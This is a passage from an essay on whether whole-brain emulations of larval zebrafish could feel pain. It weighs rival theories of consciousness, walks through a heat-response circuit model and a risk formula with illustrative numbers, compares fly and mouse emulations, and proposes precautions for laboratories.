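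Electron microscope images do not show which receptors a cell has. A modeller who doesn't know which neurons carry opioid receptors can't simulate the effect of morphine on the model's response to injury. Sneddon's criteria for pain include testing whether painkillers reduce that response.

Synapse strengths are also missing, because the microscope shows that two neurons connect but not how strongly one affects the other. Counting synapses worked as a stand-in for strength in the eye-position circuit, but it may work less well for pain, where connection strengths can change within minutes of an injury, as when skin around a burn becomes tender. Activity recordings can help, but calcium imaging is too slow to separate a neuron's individual signals. Voltage imaging is fast enough, but so far it has covered only 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at once, in a single fish.

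Most models also leave out glia, which may matter for how a larva responds to something it can't escape. Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that glia accumulate evidence that an action is futile and then suppress it. A larva simulated with only neurons might keep struggling when a real one would stop, and so fail to show one of the better signs of a change in motivation. Fish Fire&Wire could help, since it includes both the glia and a task in which the fish gives up.

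Pain normally starts in the body, so an emulated brain would need simulated skin or another source of the signals that damaged skin sends. Fish1 includes clusters of sensory neurons outside the brain, but the rest of the body was not traced. The quality of the spinal cord tissue also declines towards the tail, so signals from the trunk are harder to follow than signals from the head. simZFish has a body, but vision is its only sense.

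Data on learning are also missing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no substantial dataset exists on how connections in the larval brain change with experience. A model with fixed connections could react to a painful place but could not form new connections to help it avoid that place later. It would fail several of the tests for pain even if the fish it copied could pass them.

### An adult fish with a transparent head

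Janelia has begun moving part of its brain research to *Danionella*, a small relative of the zebrafish that stays transparent as an adult and lacks the top of its skull. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science* reported in 2026 that the institute planned to triple its space for fish and map every connection in a *Danionella* brain. About ten of its scientists worked on the species, and the institute expected that number to grow to 100 or more. It also wanted to record the brains of fish as they swim freely, which would avoid the stress of holding them still.

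An adult *Danionella* has about 650,000 neurons, four to five times as many as the fish in Fish Fire&Wire. Its social life is also richer than a week-old zebrafish's. The fish court and swim in schools, and males defend territories with loud clicks (Hamilton, 2026, *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish*).

If the first vertebrate emulation came from an adult *Danionella*, NIH's doubts about larvae would no longer apply, though Key's argument against pain in any fish still would. Scientists also know less about *Danionella* than about zebrafish. Somebody would have to test whether an injured *Danionella* seeks out a painkiller, as injured adult zebrafish appear to.

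The larval zebrafish is still far ahead of *Danionella*. Correcting the reconstruction of a *Danionella* brain will take about 160 person-years if it needs as much work per neuron as Fish Fire&Wire, although better software could reduce that. Biologist Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, calls the project a "big, risky bet". Erin O'Shea, president of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs Janelia, said she would be ecstatic if scientists understood a single complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years.

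## Whether pain would carry over into a model of the brain

Biologists could agree that a six-day-old zebrafish can suffer and still disagree about whether an accurate emulation of one can. If the emulation received the signals a burn would send, its simulated neurons would fire as the fish's would, and its simulated tail would thrash. Whether it would feel pain depends on what produces pain in a brain. That might be the pattern of cause and effect among the neurons, which software can copy. It might also be something about living cells, or about the physical structure of whatever carries out the pattern.

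### Copying a brain's organisation

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. On their view, pain is roughly the state that injury produces, that takes over an animal's attention and that makes the animal try to end it. They therefore hold that a program with the same organisation as a suffering fish would suffer too.

The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourists consider only inputs and outputs, while functionalists also require the right internal states, connected in the right way. Functionalists accuse behaviourists of attributing minds to things that have none. A functionalist can therefore deny that a simulation of a larva feels pain and still hold that an emulation would.

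One argument for functionalism uses a thought experiment in which a brain is replaced piece by piece. In the version in *What Is a Mind?*, a gadget takes over the role of one chunk of a person's brain, and the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. The person talks and acts as usual and sincerely reports that a burn hurts as much as ever. According to the argument, it would be absurd to think the experience had changed. The same reasoning applies to each further chunk, so the experience should survive when the whole brain has been replaced with gadgets.

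The argument relies on what the person would say, so applying it to a larva assumes that experience works the same way in animals that can't report it. The argument also ends with physical devices wired to one another and to a body. A program running on an ordinary processor is a different sort of thing, so someone could accept that the devices would have experiences and still doubt that the program would.

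Block's own doubts about functionalism come from another thought experiment, in which everyone in China has a radio and plays the part of one neuron, so that together they run an artificial body. If organisation were enough for experience, the population as a whole would have experiences, which Block found hard to believe. Simulating a larva's brain this way would take only about 140,000 people. Functionalists can answer that nobody who examined a brain's cells one at a time would guess that together they could feel anything either.

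### Assuming the most

Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes a principle of assuming the most, which the bioethics site BioEdge quotes. People should suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it would be wrong to pinch a mouse's tail for no good reason, it would be wrong to do the same to an emulated mouse. Sandberg also told Gizmodo that virtual mice could have virtual painkillers.

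An advantage of the rule is that researchers can decide how to run an experiment without first solving the problem of consciousness. But any uncertainty about the original animal carries over to the emulation. Someone who thinks a larva feels nothing has no reason under this rule to worry about its emulation.

But under this rule, "could have" is enough for full protection. If there were a one in ten chance that software can feel, an emulated larva would get the same protection as a living one, although the expected suffering would be a tenth as great. Jonathan Birch's approach in *The Edge of Sentience* avoids this. He discusses brain emulation as one way sentient software might arise, and he would count an emulation as a sentience candidate if it reproduced the mechanisms that make the animal one. Precautions would then depend on the risk and on how burdensome they would be.

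Birch is more suspicious of language models, because they learn from text full of people describing their feelings and can produce the signs of feeling without having any. He calls this the gaming problem. A fish emulation built purely from wiring would largely avoid it, but the problem would arise if modellers tuned the emulation until it thrashed like a burned larva, because the tuning would have produced the thrashing. The more a team relies on recordings of injured fish to fit its model, the weaker the model's response to injury is as evidence of what it feels.

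### Living cells and physical machines

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that software could feel anything. He calls his position biological naturalism. He argues that a brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive by predicting and regulating its condition, and that feelings are closely tied to that regulation. Neurons are also living cells that have to maintain themselves, so he doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate what the brain computes from what it is made of. He expects a computer model of a brain to lack feelings in the same way that a model of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

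A larva in overheating water could die, but its emulation has no temperature to regulate. Modellers could add a simulated metabolism that fails when it gets too hot, but Seth would regard that as simulating the danger in more detail without making it real.

Some simulations do reproduce the thing they copy. A simulated calculator really adds, and a chess game between two programs is really chess. The storm comparison assumes that pain is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, but pain might be like addition, which a simulation does. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticizes the philosopher John Searle for asserting that brains have special biological "causal powers" without explaining them. He also takes seriously the charge that denying minds to emulations is a "meatist" double standard. Seth offers more of an explanation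 than Searle did, because he ties feeling to regulating the body, but he still has to explain why regulating a real body would produce feeling when regulating a simulated one would not.

Aaronson thinks emulations might also differ morally from people because anyone can copy them. This matters for killing. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation that died and was restored from a backup would lose only its memories since the backup. Copying makes little difference to pain, because restoring an earlier copy of a burned larva doesn't undo any pain the burn caused.

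Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason for doubt. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and measures this power as Φ (phi). A network whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, whatever its output. Under the theory, Φ depends on a machine's physical wiring, regardless of the program it runs. Tononi and his colleagues argue that an ordinary computer divides into many tiny units, each with almost no Φ, even while it runs a perfect model of a brain.

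If the theory is right, the same emulation could be incapable of pain on an ordinary processor but capable of it on a chip whose physical parts were connected like neurons. Engineers already build brain-like chips of this kind, mainly to save energy. A safety rule based on the theory would have to regulate the hardware.

Many researchers reject integrated information theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred of them signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Aaronson showed that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple identical parts could be more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Nobody can yet calculate Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, for the larva's 140,000 neurons, let alone for a chip that copied them.

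### Whether an emulation only mimics

In 2018, Sneddon and colleagues told Shelley Adamo that artificial intelligence can only mimic responses to injury. Their claim combined several objections, only some of which apply to an emulation.

One objection to attributing pain to a model is that people write its responses. A robot fish pulls away from heat because an engineer knows that fish do. This is a good reason not to treat the robot's behaviour as evidence of pain, and a functionalist would agree, since producing the right output is not enough. The objection also applies to larval models such as simZFish, whose designers inferred its connections from recordings and behaviour. An emulation built from a traced connectome is different, because nobody would need to know in advance how a larva responds to a burn. The response would follow from the copied connections and might surprise the emulation's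 builders.

Sneddon and colleagues add that programming a response has nothing to do with replicating the internal state of a creature with a complex, evolved nervous system. But an emulation is meant to replicate internal states. If those states are what a robot lacks, a good enough emulation would have them. Evolution doesn't clearly separate an emulation from a living animal either, because the emulation's wiring would come from an animal whose ancestors survived by avoiding harm.

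The objection that carries over best concerns genes. Sneddon and colleagues point out that a painful stimulus can switch genes on, as dilute acid does in larvae, and that other processes in the cell then modify the effect. A model made only of neurons and synapses would miss any part of pain that depends on genes. Modellers could add gene activity, at great expense. Unlike Seth, someone who raised this objection would then have to accept that pain could carry over.

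So the 2018 remark doesn't rule out pain in an emulation. Sneddon's case for fish pain makes it harder for her to dismiss an emulated fish, because it rests on flexible behaviour that painkillers reduce and on a nervous system organised to produce that behaviour. A faithful emulation would have both. To deny that it felt pain, she would need a reason to think that living tissue matters, and the 2018 reply doesn't give one.

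### What Key's theory implies for a copy

Brian Key's theory gives the clearest answer for the larva. He thinks fish lack the circuits that pain requires, so a faithful copy would lack them too. On his theory, the emulation could feel pain only if a copying error added those circuits.

A copy of a mammal's cortex is a harder case for Key. His 2015 argument that the structure of neural tissue determines what it can do could be read as a claim about tissue rather than computation. In later work with Deborah Brown, however, he requires only certain computations for pain, whichever circuits perform them. Software that reproduced a mouse's cortex, with its loops and stacked predictions, would perform those computations, so the theory does not exclude it for being software.

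The theory also does not imply that the copy would feel pain, because Key and Brown describe only what pain requires, not what would be enough to produce it. The mouse emulation would pass every test they set, but they would still have to leave open whether it felt pain. Someone who otherwise found Key convincing would therefore have little reason to worry about an emulated fish, but no assurance that an emulated mouse would be free of pain.

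If Merker is right that the midbrain produces basic experience, a model of an isolated cortex might feel nothing, however detailed it was, while a model of a larva's midbrain with its sensory inputs might feel something.

### From warm water to a swim command

The theories are easier to compare on a real circuit, and one of the best studied in the larva controls how it swims in response to heat. For *A Brain-wide Circuit Model of Heat-Evoked Swimming Behavior in Larval Zebrafish* (2018), Haesemeyer, Robson and colleagues held larvae by the head in gel with their tails free and warmed them with an infrared laser. They recorded brain activity about two and a half times a second and filmed the tail at 100 frames a second. Across 40 fish, they found 24,947 neurons that responded to the heat, about 4% of those they imaged.

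The water never got hotter than 29 °C, and heat becomes noxious to a larva at about 34 °C, so the experiment shows at most how a larva responds to uncomfortable warmth. The circuit is still a reasonable place to start, because signals about harmful heat reach the brain partly through the same nerves.

The larvae either swam, beating the tail from side to side, or flicked it to one side, which in a free fish would probably be a turn on the spot. Both movements became more frequent as the temperature rose. When it fell again, the flicks soon stopped but the swimming continued for a while, which makes sense for a fish that has started to reach cooler water and should keep going straight.

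In the model, the signal passes through four steps, starting in the trigeminal ganglion, a cluster of sensory cells that serves the head. ON cells there become more active with warmth, and OFF cells become less active. Both change slowly, so their combined activity reflects little more than the current temperature. This predicts over 90% of the variation in how often larvae flick, but less than 70% of the variation in how often they swim.

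The signal then reaches part of the hindbrain, where Haesemeyer and colleagues found five types of cell. Some follow the temperature itself. Others respond briefly when it rises or falls, so the fish now has information about the direction of change. The researchers could predict about 90% of the variation in both movements using just one type that follows the warmth and one that responds as it fades.

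Each type of cell in these first two steps follows the same kind of rule. If s₁ and s₂ are the activities of the cells feeding into it, the model computes

activity(t) = g[(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂) ∗ f](t).

The weights α are positive for inputs that excite the cell and negative for inputs that inhibit it. The filter f blends the input with its own recent past, an operation written as ∗, and the curve g adjusts the result. A filter that subtracts the recent past from the present makes the cell respond to changes in the input, while one that averages over several seconds makes it track the input's level.

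In the third step, the hindbrain cells drive five types of motor-related cell, some of which are active mainly in swims and others in flicks. In the last step, these cells set the rate of each type of movement. Both steps are weighted sums. The model predicts how often larvae move on average rather than individual movements, because the same fish responds differently from one trial to the next.

Haesemeyer and colleagues then tested the model by giving larvae a pattern of heat that they hadn't used to build it. The model, which had twelve types of cell, predicted close to 90% of the variation in both movements and also predicted the activity of the hindbrain cells.

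Heat also activated much of the forebrain, including the pallium and the habenula. Haesemeyer and colleagues had good reason to leave the forebrain out of their model, because adding heat-related activity from the rest of the brain to that of the hindbrain gave only 4% more information about movement. They suggest that the forebrain monitors heat for other purposes, such as setting longer-lasting states.

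Many forebrain cells responded both to heat and to a sharp tap, which larvae try to escape, and in the habenula nearly all the cells that responded to the tap also responded to heat. Haesemeyer and colleagues suggest that cells like these might encode whether something is good or bad instead of what it is. Because the heat was mild, the cells could equally be signalling that something has changed. But if any part of the brain's response to heat bears on whether heat feels bad, it is probably the part that the model omits because it adds little to predicting swimming.

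### What each camp would want added

Nearly everyone would first want the model to cover heat above 34 °C. Only a small fraction of the trigeminal cells responded to mild warmth, and Haesemeyer and colleagues note that in mice many more of these cells respond to harmful heat. Researchers would have to record neural activity in larvae as the temperature became noxious, add the extra sensory cells, and include the pathway that carries irritant signals to the hypothalamus. The result would be a model of nociception, which few people on any side of the debate would call pain.

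To meet Sneddon's criteria, the model would need the parts that change what the animal wants: the habenula and hypothalamus, a hunger signal, opioid receptors and connections that change with experience. An experimenter could then test whether a hungry emulated larva stayed in painfully hot water to reach food, whether simulated morphine changed this trade-off, and whether the emulation learned to go where the water contained a painkiller. If the emulation passed these tests because of its copied circuits, it would meet the standard that convinces Sneddon that adult fish feel pain.

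Mason and Lavery would see the twelve-cell model as another system that responds to heat but presumably feels nothing. It gives them a new reason to discount real larvae's swimming away from heat as evidence of pain. They want better tests on living fish before anyone draws conclusions, and an emulation passing those tests would mean little until a real fish had passed them too.

On Merker's account, the missing parts are the tectum and its neighbours. The heat circuit has a single kind of input and does not select between escape and other actions. A model in which the larva had to weigh heat against approaching prey and its own hunger, while controlling a single body, would be much closer to what he means by basic experience. It would also be close to Birch's threshold for a sentience candidate.

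Key and Brown would look for prediction of the circuit's own processing. A second circuit would have to predict the hindbrain's response from the trigeminal signal, and a third, which also received visual information, would have to predict the second circuit's prediction. An engineer could add both to the heat model with a few extra units. But if Key is right about fish, no larva has these circuits, so adding them would make the model a less accurate copy of the larva. Key's is the only position in the fish debate on which making a model of the larva more accurate would bring it no closer to pain.

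Seth would not accept any addition to the software as enough for the model to feel pain. Integrated information theory would require physical loops in the machine. The heat model's signals pass only forwards, so it wouldn't qualify even if someone built it out of neuron-like parts.

What follows from Sandberg's rule of assuming the most about a model depends on what the model copies. A twelve-type circuit copies a small part of the brain that hardly anyone believes could suffer by itself, so the rule gives little reason to treat the model as able to suffer. The rule starts to matter somewhere between this circuit and the whole larva, but Sandberg's wording doesn't specify where.

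### Accuracy comes in degrees

Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, doubt that a model becomes good enough at any single point. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), they define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the original. They write about emulated people, but the engineering choices are the same for a fish. Modellers can choose whether to divide each neuron into thousands of compartments or only a few, how precisely to store each synapse's strength, and how short to make the time step. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing required. Most of these choices are matters of degree, and small errors may add up.

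Linssen and Koene recommend comparing the emulation with the original on a large set of tests of both neural activity and behaviour. They expect different groups to choose different compromises, and they think a full set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient.

They assume that an emulated person would have sensations, and they report that nobody agrees on which capacities give an upload moral status. They don't claim that moral status rises with fidelity, and there are good reasons not to add that step by assuming, for example, that a model with half the fidelity would have half the capacity for pain.

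A single accuracy score for an emulation can hide errors that matter for welfare. The model of the heat circuit predicts very accurately how often a larva swims, but it doesn't represent whether the warmth is unpleasant. An emulation of the whole larva might closely match a real one in vision and hunting but be badly wrong about injury, because laboratories have recorded the first two at length but not the third. A welfare assessment depends on how accurately the emulation reproduces the circuits that respond to damage and those that make an animal mind it.

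A less accurate model could also suffer more than the animal. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that cheaply made emulations of people would be prone to mental disorders, including new ones that no biological brain develops. In fish, the experiments on restrained animals suggest that the body's own opioids can dampen the response to injury. A modeller might trace the nociceptive pathways correctly but leave out the opioid system, because electron microscope images don't show which cells have the receptors. The simulated larva would then have no opioids to dampen its response. If software can feel pain, that larva might hurt more than a real one with the same burn.

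Nobody knows whether experience fades as a model gets cruder, or stays the same until some essential part is missing and then stops. Key's list of requirements suggests a fairly sharp cut-off, as does any theory on which experience requires a specific ingredient. Most functionalists could accept either possibility. Until someone knows, a crude model of the whole larva deserves some caution, particularly if it includes the midbrain and habenula and its makers designed it to respond to injury.

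Testing whether an emulation responds to a burn as a larva does might itself cause pain, both in the fish and in the emulation. A laboratory would have to burn real larvae, simulate the same burn in the emulation, and compare the responses. Only the part of the experiment that uses living fish would require permission.

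## Whether the risk rises sharply at the larval zebrafish

A model of a larval zebrafish can contain suffering only if a living larva can suffer and the model keeps whatever makes that possible. The same goes for a model of a fly or a mouse, so one formula covers all three:

risk per run = p × t × s

Here p is the probability that the animal can suffer, and t is the probability that, if it can, the model preserves what makes it able to. The last factor, s, is how bad the run would be if both are true. It depends on the experiment as well as the animal, since simulating a burn is worse than simulating an hour of drifting stripes. The unit for s is arbitrary. In the examples below, s is 1 for a run that is as bad as one minute of being burned is for a mouse.

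To compare the larva (L) with the fly (F), divide one risk by the other:

risk(L) / risk(F) = (p(L) / p(F)) × (t(L) / t(F)) × (s(L) / s(F))

If the two models are equally faithful, the middle fraction is 1, so the comparison depends only on the animals. Two people could then agree that a larva model is ten times as risky as a fly model but disagree about how large either risk is, because one thinks software almost certainly feels nothing and the other thinks it easily could.

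### Why fidelity may not cancel

We can write t as q × m, where q is the chance that software can feel anything at all and m is the chance that, if it can, a particular model includes the parts that matter. Because q concerns software in general, it cancels out of the ratio even when one model is much better than the other, but m cancels only if the models are equally good.

They probably won't be. Biologists have finished and checked the wiring map of the adult fly's brain and have worked out which chemical most of its neurons release, but they are still correcting the larval zebrafish's map. The zebrafish map does come with a recording of the same animal's brain activity, a combination that Zanichelli and colleagues call exceptionally rare.

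The value of t is conditional on the animal being able to suffer. If even a fly can suffer, suffering probably requires little more than a suitably organised small nervous system, which software could copy. If only mammals can, it might depend on something particular to mammals that is harder to copy. A person could therefore reasonably give a fly model a higher t than a mouse model of equal quality, which would make the rise in risk from fly to mouse smaller than the difference in p suggests. The effect is probably modest, since Seth's view allows flies to feel pain but still rules it out for software.

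### Three illustrative sets of numbers

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. They show what three positions imply if t is 0.02 for every model. That value could be the product of a one in five chance that software can feel and a one in ten chance that the model has the right parts.

| Position | Fly (p × t × s) | Larva (p × t × s) | Mouse (p × t × s) | Fly to larva | Larva to mouse |
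|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish probably feel pain, insects probably do not | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.004 | 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.018 | 40 times | 4.5 times |
| Equal belief in each of Birch's five positions | 0.2 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.004 | 0.37 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0074 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.016 | 1.9 times | 2.2 times |
| Pain needs a cortex | 0.01 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0002 | 0.02 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0004 | 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.019 | 2 times | 48 times |

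The equal split gives the fly one fifth, because it counts as sentient only on the position that some invertebrate structure can do the midbrain's job. The larva's 0.37 is the midpoint of the 0.32 to 0.42 range that the same method gave for fish of 5 to 7 dpf. The mouse counts as sentient on every position except the one that requires a primate brain.

In the top row, the risk rises fortyfold from fly to larva, but the absolute increase is only 0.0039. A thousand runs of the larva model would contain about as much expected suffering as burning one mouse for four minutes, and the same number of runs of the fly model would contain a fortieth of that.

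Someone who splits belief equally sees almost no jump in risk from the fly to the larva, but puts the risk of a larva run at 0.0074, nearly twice the figure of someone who sees a fortyfold jump. The ratio in the top row is large mainly because the fly's risk is so small. A laboratory deciding how to treat an emulated larva should therefore care more about the larva's own risk than about how far it exceeds the fly's.

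Raising t from 0.02 to 0.5 multiplies every risk in the table by 25 and leaves the ratios unchanged. The larva in the top row would then have a risk of 0.1 per run, and ten runs would have the same expected suffering as one burned mouse. Whether the jump matters in practice therefore depends heavily on t, which the ratio does not show.

### The case for a jump at the fish

On the path from worm to mouse, fish are the first animals that biologists have seen choose a worse place to get a painkiller. Fish also share the habenula and opioid receptors with mammals, so they could have inherited pain from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately.

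If flies feel pain, then either the last common ancestor of flies and vertebrates already felt it, or pain evolved at least twice. That ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a far simpler nervous system than flies or vertebrates have. Both explanations are possible, but someone who finds the fish experiments convincing can reasonably give flies a much lower probability of feeling pain.

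The law draws a line in the same place, since European rules protect young zebrafish and not fruit flies. But lawmakers have not always required a backbone. Weir reports in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that the British law covering octopuses and crabs recently led to a ban on boiling crabs and lobsters alive. Ministers included those animals after Birch's review of the evidence, so flies may lack protection only because nobody has pressed their case.

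Fish may have more experimental evidence of pain than flies partly because biologists have looked for it longer and harder in fish. A species that few people have tested will have little evidence of pain whether or not it suffers. The best fish evidence also comes from adults, so the jump in evidence from an adult fly to a week-old fish is smaller than the jump to an adult fish.

### The case for no jump

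FlyWire, the project that mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly, lists 139,255 checked neurons, about as many as Janelia gives for its six-day-old zebrafish. The fly's brain is also fully developed and controls courtship, fighting, egg-laying and flight, whereas the larva is still growing most of its forebrain.

Neuron counts are weak evidence, though. Most neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, and people with damage to the cerebellum still feel pain. The way insects respond to injury is a better argument for the fly.

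In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between heated and unheated feeders marked with different colours. When all the feeders held equally sweet sugar water, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the sugar in the unheated feeders got weaker, the bees went to the hot feeders more often. They chose using colours they had learned, which suggests that the brain adjusted the response to heat and that the nerve endings alone did not produce it.

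Anyone who counts the goldfish's trade-off between hunger and shocks as evidence of pain should count the bees' behaviour as some evidence too. In another review that year, *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Birch and colleagues judged insects by eight criteria and found that adult flies and mosquitoes met six, enough for what they called strong evidence of pain. Mason and Lavery would object to any such list of criteria, but their objection counts equally against the evidence for pain in fish.

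Insects also behave in ways that are hard to reconcile with pain. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues pointed out that insects walk on injured legs without limping and that a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. Rose makes a similar argument about trout that take a second hook, but the locust is a more extreme case. Insects seem to pass some of the tests for pain that fish pass and to fail others more badly than fish do.

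Published estimates mostly put fish somewhat above insects. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated how much welfare various farmed animals can have compared with a human, allowing for the chance that they are not sentient. Its estimates therefore combine p and the greatest possible s. The medians were 0.089 for carp, 0.071 for honeybees, 0.056 for salmon and 0.013 for black soldier flies. Salmon are slightly below honeybees, but the figure for carp is about seven times the figure for black soldier flies, which belong to the same order as fruit flies.

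These figures are for adult fish, and the uncertainty in each is much larger than the differences between them. Rethink Priorities gave no figure for a zebrafish larva. Lowering the carp's figure to account for a larva's youth would make it less than seven times the black soldier fly's.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness gives no numbers and puts fish and insects in the same category, below mammals and birds. Someone who took those categories as a guide would expect no rise in risk from the fly to the larval zebrafish and a clear rise at the mouse.

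### The case for a later jump

NIH's view of larvae implies that the risk rises after the first week, as the forebrain develops. If suffering requires the abilities that Valente's zebrafish first showed reliably in the third week, the welfare risk of emulating a week-old larva would be closer to that of emulating a fly than an adult fish.

The evidence for a jump at a particular age is poor, but the age matters to modellers because Janelia's work on adult *Danionella* means that somebody plans to copy an older fish. If NIH is right about larvae and Sneddon is right about adult fish, the larger rise in risk would be between two fish, a larval zebrafish and an adult *Danionella*.

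If Key is right, the risk rises sharply only when the emulated animal has a cortex. A faithful model of any fish would then be as safe as a faithful model of a fly, and the only step that matters would be the mouse. Nearly everybody accepts that mice can feel pain, so for a mouse emulation there is little doubt about p and the only real question is t.

The possible increase in risk from larva to mouse depends partly on how likely the larva is to be able to suffer. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a mouse is at most 1/p(L) times as likely to be able to suffer as a larva. If the larva's chance is one in three, the mouse's is at most three times as high. A sceptic who expects a jump as large as the one in the table's bottom row must either be nearly certain that fish feel nothing, which the experiments with trout and adult zebrafish do not allow, or believe that a mouse's pain is far worse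 than a fish's.

There is also more time to prepare for a mouse emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to around $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. At that price, a mouse brain with 100 million neurons would cost about $10 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) lists fish and mice as Google's next targets.

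### The fly models already running

A fourth answer is that the risk depends on the quality of the model and hardly at all on the species. The fly is the best species for testing this, because people are already running models of a whole fly brain.

The model behind most of them comes from Philip Shiu and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Biologists call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else goes into it. Every neuron has the same threshold, the same resting voltage and the same delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

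w(i, j) = k × A(i, j)

where A(i, j) is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits. The constant k is the same for the entire brain, and Shiu's team found it by trial and error. The model still reproduces some of what a fly does. Sugar-sensing neurons set off the feeding circuit, and neurons that detect touch on the antennae set off the circuit for grooming.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" for it. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described a more modest system. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly, which changes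 what the body senses next.

The fly walks towards a virtual banana, stops to clean off virtual dust and eats. Its brain sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "go forward", to separate controllers that move the legs. Engineers trained these controllers to imitate a walking fly. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands down from the brain, and the model uses only a few of them. The company calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. The model largely lacks internal states such as hunger, hormones and learning.

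It matters for welfare that a user can switch on the model's bitter-sensing neurons, which signal something a fly avoids, and that the model has almost nothing through which an animal might mind the taste. It has no hunger to weigh against bitterness, and it can't learn to avoid the place where it tasted something bad. It would therefore fail Sneddon's tests, and its t is probably tiny.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence about t. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to translate activity in a model of a worm's wiring into the walking of an adult fly's body. A viewer could easily take the result for a fly. If a worm's connectome can drive a fly's legs through a trained network, then walking produced by a fly's connectome through trained controllers does little to show that anyone has copied a fly.

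For now, the risk seems to depend more on a model's fidelity than on whether it models a fly or a larva. If, again purely for illustration, t is 0.00002 for current fly models and would be 0.02 for a faithful one, improving the fly model would multiply the risk by 1,000. Replacing a fly with a larva at the same fidelity would multiply it by 1.9 on the equal split and by 40 in the table's top row. The first larval models might be less risky than the best fly models of the same year. If the larva's t were a tenth of the fly's, its risk on the equal split would be about a fifth as high.

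But the risk doesn't depend on fidelity alone. A perfect copy of an animal that feels nothing poses no risk on any view, so the risk can't exceed p, however good the model. Once laboratories can copy flies and larval zebrafish about equally well, any remaining difference in risk will come from differences between the animals.

### How people reacted to the flies

Andregg's claim that his company had uploaded a fly set off an argument about welfare within a day. Braathen (2026), in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, assumed that researchers had fully copied the fly's brain and thought the copy should, in theory, feel pleasure and pain. He asked whether people could improve the world by running millions of such flies in ideal conditions. The formula applies to pleasure as well as suffering, so if t is tiny, the benefit of a million happy flies would also be tiny.

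The second wave was much larger. On 3 September 2026 Google and its partners released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons. Within three days Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, had connected a model based on it to the video game Doom. When the player takes damage, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), a Hungarian article, adds that Wormuth then gave a simulated fly $100 to trade in bitcoin, and that a loss activates two neurons that handle unpleasant stimuli.

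Some people were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and the models are not conscious. Many of the demonstrations make little use of the connectome. The maker of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned a single track and barely used its visual input. Arie Matsliah, a researcher at Princeton, told the New York Times that the programmers make assumptions about the missing parts of the fly or replace them with non-biological parts, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026). Wormuth doubts that his fly is conscious but thinks people may one day have something similar for the human brain.

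Qubit likewise states that nothing conscious is suffering. It also reports that someone who felt sorry for the flies built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, gives the most considered account of the unease. He thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop, but the lack of respect bothers him. He asks what people who get used to treating a copied fly as a toy will do with a copy of a cat, or of a human baby. His argument is about habits, so it doesn't depend on p or t for the fly. It applies more strongly to the zebrafish, which is the next animal on the path and is more likely to feel pain.

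The episode is informative even if none of those models felt anything. People took three days to get from a public map to a simulation with a punishment signal, using AI coding tools that let them build it from a few prompts. Whoever releases a working larval model should expect people to do the same with it.

### Precautions for an emulated larva

Precautions for larval zebrafish can be specific because biologists already know which of their cells detect injury and what temperature harms them. Most of these precautions would cost a laboratory very little, which matters for Birch's proportionality test.

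The simplest precaution is to leave out noxious input. Janelia's map includes sensory organs outside the brain, so modellers could identify many of the cells that respond to damage and keep simulated heat above 34 °C, acid and injury from reaching them. Holding these cells at the level of activity they have in an undisturbed larva would be safer than deleting them. Some people feel pain in a limb after losing the nerves that served it, and a brain model deprived of a normal input might malfunction in a similar way.

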